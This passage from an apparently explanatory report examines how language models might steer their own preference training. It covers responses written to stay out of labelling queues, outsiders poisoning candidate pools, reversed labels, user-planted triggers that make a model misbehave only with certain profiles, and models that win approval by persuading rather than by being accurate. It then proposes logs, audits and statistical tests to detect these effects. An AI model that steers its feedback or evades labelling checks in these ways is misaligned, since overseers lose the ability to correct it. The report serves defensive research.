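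The method produced more disagreement. Formenti and colleagues set a disagreement threshold that 10% of the untrained models' comparisons exceeded, and 33.7% of the trained models' comparisons exceeded it. According to an AI judge, 9.6% of all the trained models' comparisons were above the threshold and also exposed an error, up from 4.4% for the untrained models. But the share of high-disagreement comparisons that exposed an error fell from roughly 44% to about 30%, so high disagreement was a less reliable sign of a mistake after training.

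The model that wrote second was rewarded for making the ensemble disagree, and the one that wrote first was rewarded for keeping it in agreement. Neither reward depended on which response won, so neither encouraged a model to push the verdicts one way. The experiment also involved no human annotators, and the researchers didn't retrain the ensemble on the new comparisons. However, the first model's training suggests that a language model could influence what gets labelled by learning to write responses on which it is hard to make the ensemble disagree, which could keep those responses out of the labelling queue.

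The evidence that models learn to influence feedback through their answers, particularly when the feedback comes from users, is much stronger than the evidence that they do so through the comparisons they choose or the questions they ask. None of the studies reported here shows a language model steering its own training by choosing comparisons. Merker and colleagues' robot tells people what to pay attention to, but it frames its questions to learn what they want and doesn't benefit from any particular answer. None of the studies measures whether an AI that interviews people about their preferences, or asks them clarifying questions, pushes them towards answers that suit its training.

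### Outsiders who add to the pool

A selection rule is predictable, so someone who can add items to the pool may be able to design them to be selected for labelling. Formenti and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of the possible effect. At a stricter threshold, which 1% of the untrained models' comparisons exceeded, 11.2% of the trained models' comparisons did. If an outsider with equally effective items supplied 1% of a pool, and the rule selected everything above that threshold, the outsider's items would make up about 10% of the labelled data. However, Formenti and colleagues trained with direct access to the ensemble's scores, which an outsider would normally lack.

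If an outsider got an item labelled, honest annotators would still choose the label, so the main effects would be a wasted budget and a skewed dataset. The risk is greater if the outsider also gives feedback. Williams and colleagues warn that some users might deliberately reward harmful behaviour, and could even train a model to behave badly only with people who have a certain profile.

Wrong labels do the most damage on close comparisons, which many uncertainty rules collect. Wu trained reward models on Anthropic's preference data after reversing 30% of the labels. The smaller of two reward models changed its preference on 23% of pairs when the reversed labels were on the clearest pairs, and on 40% when they were on the closest. Wu chose which labels to reverse, so the experiment measures the effect of bad labels but not how easily an attacker could introduce them.

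Ordinary quality checks can miss the problem. Reversing a random 10% of labels lowered the reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. With half the labels reversed, using the reward model to pick the best of up to 64 responses worked no better than picking at random, yet the scores it gave the chosen responses kept rising as the number of options grew. Wu also describes an accidental case in UltraFeedback, where correcting a scoring bug changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples. People found the bug by manually inspecting the data months after its release.

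Developers can limit how many selected items come from any one source and fill part of the budget with randomly selected items. Neither measure requires them to recognise a malicious item.

### Logs and audits

To look for steering, a developer needs to log every comparison the system could have chosen, not only the ones it chose. Each entry should include the comparison's score, its chance of selection, who added the prompt, and which model version wrote each response. The log should also keep the exact screen the annotator saw, including any explanation, and the system's prediction before the annotator answered. A program outside the learner's control should draw a random set of comparisons from the same pool and show them with neutral wording.

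One simple test is to compare the system's predictions with people's actual choices. Suppose the system predicts that brief answers will win half of the comparisons it chooses, and they win 60%. About 200 judgments would give an 80% chance of detecting that gap. If the same gap appears in the random comparisons, the system's predictions are probably wrong about what people like. If it appears only in the chosen ones, the choice or framing of the questions may be responsible.

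That test misses a system that correctly predicts how its own wording will change people's minds, a possibility that follows from Carroll and colleagues' analysis. Developers can test for it by randomly assigning annotators to see the same comparison with or without the AI's framing. They would need about 390 answers to each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift from 50% to 60%.

Neither test shows whether people are right. To find that out, developers need some questions with checkable answers, and experts who have more time than the annotators. If approval rises while accuracy stays flat, as it did in Wen and colleagues' experiment, the model is probably becoming more persuasive. Reading the model's internal activations isn't yet a good substitute. Wen and colleagues tried a method that almost perfectly detects faults researchers have planted in a model, but it did little better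 than chance on the model in their experiment.

Averages can also hide influence on a small group. If a model misbehaves only with 2% of users, a random sample of 500 conversations will include about ten with those users. Williams and colleagues found that standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference in this case. They suggest inspecting outputs from the same kinds of conversation that the model trained on, because a general benchmark may not include the trigger for the behaviour. Developers should also compare results across groups of annotators or users.

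Wu found that comparing several reward models trained from different random starts could detect label corruption as low as 10%. A single model could detect corruption from 20%, but only when compared with a clean reference model. Few developers have such a reference, so it would help to set aside a small, carefully checked dataset before active selection begins.

Random comparisons also miss kinds of answer that the language model has stopped writing, because they come from the same pool. Developers can fill this gap by adding responses from an older, frozen version of the model and from other models to the random comparisons.
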